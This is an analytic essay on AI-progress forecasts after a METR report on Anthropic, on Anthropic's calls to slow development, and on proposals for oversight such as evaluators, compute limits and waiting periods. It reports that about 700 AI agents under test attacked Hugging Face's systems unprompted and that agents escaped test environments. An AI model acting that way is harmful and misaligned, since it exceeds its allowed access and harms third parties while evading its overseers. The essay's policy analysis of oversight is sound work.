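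Naam makes a related objection to the forecasts, using data on work inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Much shorter horizons are to be expected on internal projects, which are messier than benchmark tasks, but automated research would have to handle that messiness. Naam's data do not cover Anthropic, whose data most influenced the forecasters who revised their forecasts.

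Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together, takes a position between theirs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has spent the last year and a half arguing that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

### If the doubled pace lasts, compounds or fades

METR measured the recent pace, but a date also depends on what the pace does next and how far away the event is. Suppose an event requires a further 45 points on Anthropic's capability index, starting on 5 November 2026. At the old pace of 15 points a year, it would take three years. There are three simple possibilities for the new pace:

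- It stays at 29 points a year. The event is then 45/29, or about 1.6 years away.
- It compounds, doubling again every year. After t years the pace is 29 × 2^t, and the index gains 45 points in just over one year.
- It fades, with the extra 14 points a year halving every year. The pace is then 15 + 14 × 2^(−t), and the event is about two years away.

The same calculation for nearer and more distant events gives these dates:

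| Points still needed | Pace compounds | Pace stays doubled | Pace fades | Old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 45 | November 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 | November 2029 |
| 90 | July 2028 | December 2029 | July 2031 | November 2032 |

Assuming that the speedup compounds rather than fades changes the forecast date by only five months for an event 30 points away, but by three years for one 90 points away. Forecasters can therefore roughly agree on when AI will automate AI research and still disagree widely on when superintelligence will arrive.

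Nobody knows how many index points any of these events requires. The straight-line forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027 implies that one is roughly 20 to 25 points away. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is a much stronger claim. Even if the pace doubles every year, the index gains only about 42 points in the first year, which is less than three years of progress at the old pace. For the extrapolation to hold, superintelligence must already be within about 42 points, or progress must compound much faster.

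### How independent the forecasts are

Most of the forecasters who revised their forecasts were reacting to the same report about one company. If METR overestimated AI's share of the speedup, their new forecasts are all likely to be too early. Todd's extrapolation and one of the AI Futures Project's appear to use the same Anthropic graph, so their agreement on late 2027 adds little support for either. The productivity trend also uses reports from Anthropic's staff.

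The forecasters also consult one another. Cotra, who works at METR, thanks Greenblatt for help with her model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. She, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on or discussed Greenblatt's 2025 post, as did Megan Kinniment, who later co-wrote METR's tests of public models. In August, Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for coding uplift partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety and the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities have converged on the same expectations.

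The number of forecasts that agree matters much less when the forecasters share errors. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent forecasts. The 0.8 is only a guess, but five similar dates may be little better evidence than one.

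These people do not simply copy one another, though. In a joint August post, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder differed by more than two years. The sceptics share sources too, since Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to argue against the forecasts. Erdil's and Naam's arguments depend less on METR's report, but Erdil works for one of Anthropic's competitors. Clark made his forecast before the report, but he co-founded Anthropic, and his evidence included METR's time horizons and a forecast by Cotra.

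Forecasters outside this circle have a worse recent record, which limits their use as a check. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to take early dates for automated research seriously. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has yet seen what happens after AI takes over AI research.

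## Anthropic's calls to slow down, its share sale and proposals for oversight

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that all AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). Almost eight weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their old rate, and two weeks after that the company sold shares to the public. Critics accuse Anthropic of speeding up in a race that it calls dangerous.

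### What Amodei asked for

One of the two reasons Amodei gave in his essay of 12 September was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A month earlier, Anthropic's public risk report had put the speedup of the company's own research below a factor of two. The two descriptions give very different impressions, although a speedup of 1.9 would fit both.

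His other reason was an incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents being tested attacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that investigators counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

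Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act as agents, so researchers could learn little from them about how agents go wrong. Researchers can learn more from current models, which can act as agents. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years to work on safety before models reach critical levels of capability. He would let companies continue training models, but he wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

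His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require it of them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
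3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic therefore did not promise in September to slow down on its own. The second step needs government help because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Vonk reports that this step would require an antitrust waiver, and that Amodei considers the strongest form of global coordination unlikely.

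The essay appeared a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too.

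### The share sale and the second essay

Anthropic filed its registration for the share sale on 26 October, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic held the offering on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). The price was $83 a share, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

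Eleven days after the offering, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation. He also listed steps that Anthropic was taking by itself, which Parekh summarises:

- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.
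- It has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.
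- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day period could get longer over time.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, after dipping below $83 the week before. Investors do not seem to have viewed the delay as a serious threat to the company's profits, though many things can move a share price in one morning.

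### The charge of inconsistency

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, made the charge within a week of the first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. It was preparing its share sale, had barely managed two profitable quarters in a row and was promoting a $30 trillion addressable market, which is the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer.

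Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter introducing the article, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This charge is harder to answer because it would apply even to a completely honest executive.

METR's finding gave Anthropic something to gain from its own warnings, since a doubled pace of development appeals to investors. METR's measurement can't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice to slow down, because it covers the year to October 2026 and the company built most of the models from that period before Amodei wrote his essay. Anthropic's later conduct is more relevant. It introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, about two months after the essay, and didn't announce its first delay to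 training until eleven weeks after the essay.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the new steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days, and in practice less, since staff could keep making progress with the previous model.

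With the six-week training delay included, Anthropic could gain at most about four months, compared with the "year or two" that Amodei said would make a real difference. His proposed law would come much closer, because it would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and six such waits would gain at most 12 to 18 months. The wait Anthropic has imposed on itself is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei thinks the law should require.

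### Anthropic's defence

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

He thinks a leading company can also influence its competitors to adopt safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

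A company that slows down alone can delay the most advanced models by no more than its lead, which supports part of the case against doing so. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor that improves at the same pace, and Anthropic then halves its pace. The competitor catches up after six months and leads from then on. The most advanced models arrive three months later than they would have, however long Anthropic keeps to its slower pace.

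But by the same arithmetic, Anthropic could use up its lead before anyone overtook it. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a long time, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The doubled pace may also have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because a company that improves faster than its competitors gains time to wait for them. That argument is stronger when the competitor is Google, which reported no significant acceleration, than when it is OpenAI, whose models seem to have been improving almost as fast as Anthropic's.

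Anthropic can also point out that it gave METR access, which METR used to publicly dispute part of the company's risk report. Under the terms Vonk describes, Anthropic cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. But it redacted most of the key evidence. It also chooses its evaluators and writes their contracts, and METR cannot make it do anything.

The best evidence for the defence is the kind of law Amodei wants. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him asking for a federal law that would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and under which a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A company that only wished to look responsible would probably favour a weak federal law that stopped states from going further. Amodei's rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small competitors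 would not bear the cost.

Mowshowitz agrees with him on state law and liability, but thinks even the "top" of the race to the top is woefully inadequate. A company gives up little by supporting a law that hasn't passed, and a speed limit that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's advantage.

Anthropic has so far kept its promises, but they were small. Its strongest excuse for not doing more is the risk of losing its lead, but that risk cannot explain why it has given up so little of it.

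### Subpoenas, outside assessments and compulsory reporting

After METR's report, the journalist Kelsey Piper called on the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who reports the proposal, supports it and wants legislators to see the full assessment and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, so a committee could use one to obtain the redacted evidence without Anthropic's agreement and read it in private.

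Secrecy would then depend largely on the committee's restraint, because the US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. Subpoenaing only METR's report could also discourage other companies from inviting evaluators in, since a company that had never done so would have no report to hand over. Mowshowitz's broader version partly avoids this problem, because Congress could demand internal data from any developer. Legislators would still need expert help, since METR's team did not fully agree on what the evidence meant.

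Regular outside assessments would make the evidence less dependent on one company's invitation. Amodei proposes a law requiring evaluators inside every frontier company. He compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's second essay partly addresses this objection by adding compulsory tests. The government or licensed outsiders would run the tests and could block both the release of a model and further training inside the company.

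These assessments would need few people. METR's study took about 27 weeks of one person's work, so two such studies a year at each of five companies would take about 270 weeks, or roughly six people working full time. It would be harder to find experts who understand model training, don't depend on the companies for access and have no wish to work for them. The law would also have to specify which evidence a company may withhold and who reviews that decision, because METR had the right to publish its conclusions, yet readers still could not check its reasoning.

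Compulsory reporting addresses a different problem. Outsiders often learn of a model only when the company releases it, and by then the company may have spent months using it to help build its successor. Brinsa argues that this delay "becomes the window in which oversight either happens or doesn't". Amodei proposes that companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. A law could go further and require companies to report the measures METR relied on, including the date most staff got access to each model, its benchmark scores and the growth in compute used for training and experiments.

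Companies would probably object that such figures help competitors, though a regulator could receive them in confidence. A more lasting problem is that companies can easily define measures of automation in ways that flatter them. A company that wanted to look less automated could have a person approve each change and record the work as human-led. Regulators would need common definitions and a right to inspect the underlying records.

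### Compute limits and human control

A government could also limit how much computing power a developer uses for AI research. Chips are easier to count than ideas, and researchers need them no matter how much Claude speeds up their work. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, halving the compute for experiments would slow the improvement of methods by about 27%. The limit would have to cut experiment compute to about a fifth to cancel the 2.1-fold speedup in methods that METR's central figures imply. A milder limit would be enough if labour is a poorer substitute for chips than the formula assumes.

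The main difficulty in limiting compute for research is telling research apart from other uses. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and a company can learn a good deal about a new method from a large training run for a commercial model. Better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so a fixed limit would gradually become less restrictive. A limit on all of a company's compute would be simpler to enforce but would restrict its ordinary business. If only one country imposed a limit, research could move elsewhere. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips for China, which would limit compute there but not at Anthropic.

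Proposals for human control focus on who makes the decisions, whatever the pace of development. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to require the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) describes the purpose as keeping humans in the loop.

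A waiting period gives people time to test a model before it influences the next one, but they may not use that time well, and once the wait ends the model could do nearly all the research. A direct requirement for human approval would apply all year, but a company could meet it by having someone sign a summary that Claude wrote. The two would work better together if an outside evaluator had to confirm during the wait that staff can explain how the company built the new model and what it plans to change in the next one.

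### Defining self-improvement in law

All rules of this kind depend on a definition of AI that improves AI, and Lorica thinks METR's report makes the question of how to define it more pressing. Amodei has used the term "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. In September he wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. By the end of November he distinguished today's activities from "full" self-improvement, which AI cannot yet carry out.

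In a passage quoted by Häggström, Amodei says that self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model designs its successor without human involvement. A law that covered the whole spectrum would ban ordinary programming tools, but one that covered only the far end would apply too late.

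The waiting period is based on time, so no one has to measure how much AI speeds up research. This is an advantage because METR, even after eleven weeks inside the company, could only narrow that figure to between 1.3 and 3. But several of the waiting period's terms would still be hard to apply.

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would be hard to turn into a rule. If a law required a wait whenever a model scored 5 points higher on a capability index than its immediate predecessor, a developer could improve its models 2 points at a time and never have to wait. If the law instead measured the gain from the last model that had triggered a wait, a company gaining 29 points a year would pass the threshold about every nine weeks. With a 90-day wait, it would have a new restricted model before it could fully use the previous one. The margin of error on a single model's score can also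 be 4 points or more, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree over whether a wait had begun.

The purpose of the research is just as hard to determine. Anthropic's voluntary rule allows safety research during the 14 days. Its April project on supervising a strong model with a weak one counted as safety research, but a method that worked would also make capable models easier to train. If the law were based on researchers' intentions, companies could relabel their projects as safety research. A rule based on results would be fairer in principle, but nobody knows the results until the next model exists.

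A list of restricted activities, such as designing training methods or choosing experiments for the next large run, would make it clearer to companies what is restricted. The list would need frequent revision, which is a reason to have an agency maintain it rather than fix it in a statute. Records of which model did which work would also help an inspector more than any general definition, and Anthropic already plans to keep such records of its critical development work.

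### What officials have done

In August, before METR's finding, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking Anthropic and OpenAI how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also called for hearings. According to Parekh, Washington dismissed the idea of pacing as a hoax after Amodei's September essay. But at the end of November, Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had since advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

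On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report within a week. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne wanted the company either to supply the full report or to justify each redaction separately.

Anthropic did neither. In the reply of 4 December, White called METR's findings serious and said the committee was right to examine them, but gave one general reason for all the redactions. White also cited Amodei's two essays and Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute as signs of the company's good faith.

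Byrne (2026) then asked for a confidential copy and dropped the request for separate justifications. He argued that the committee must have evidence to judge the risks facing the country. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they have little practical means of punishing a refusal, especially by a company based abroad.
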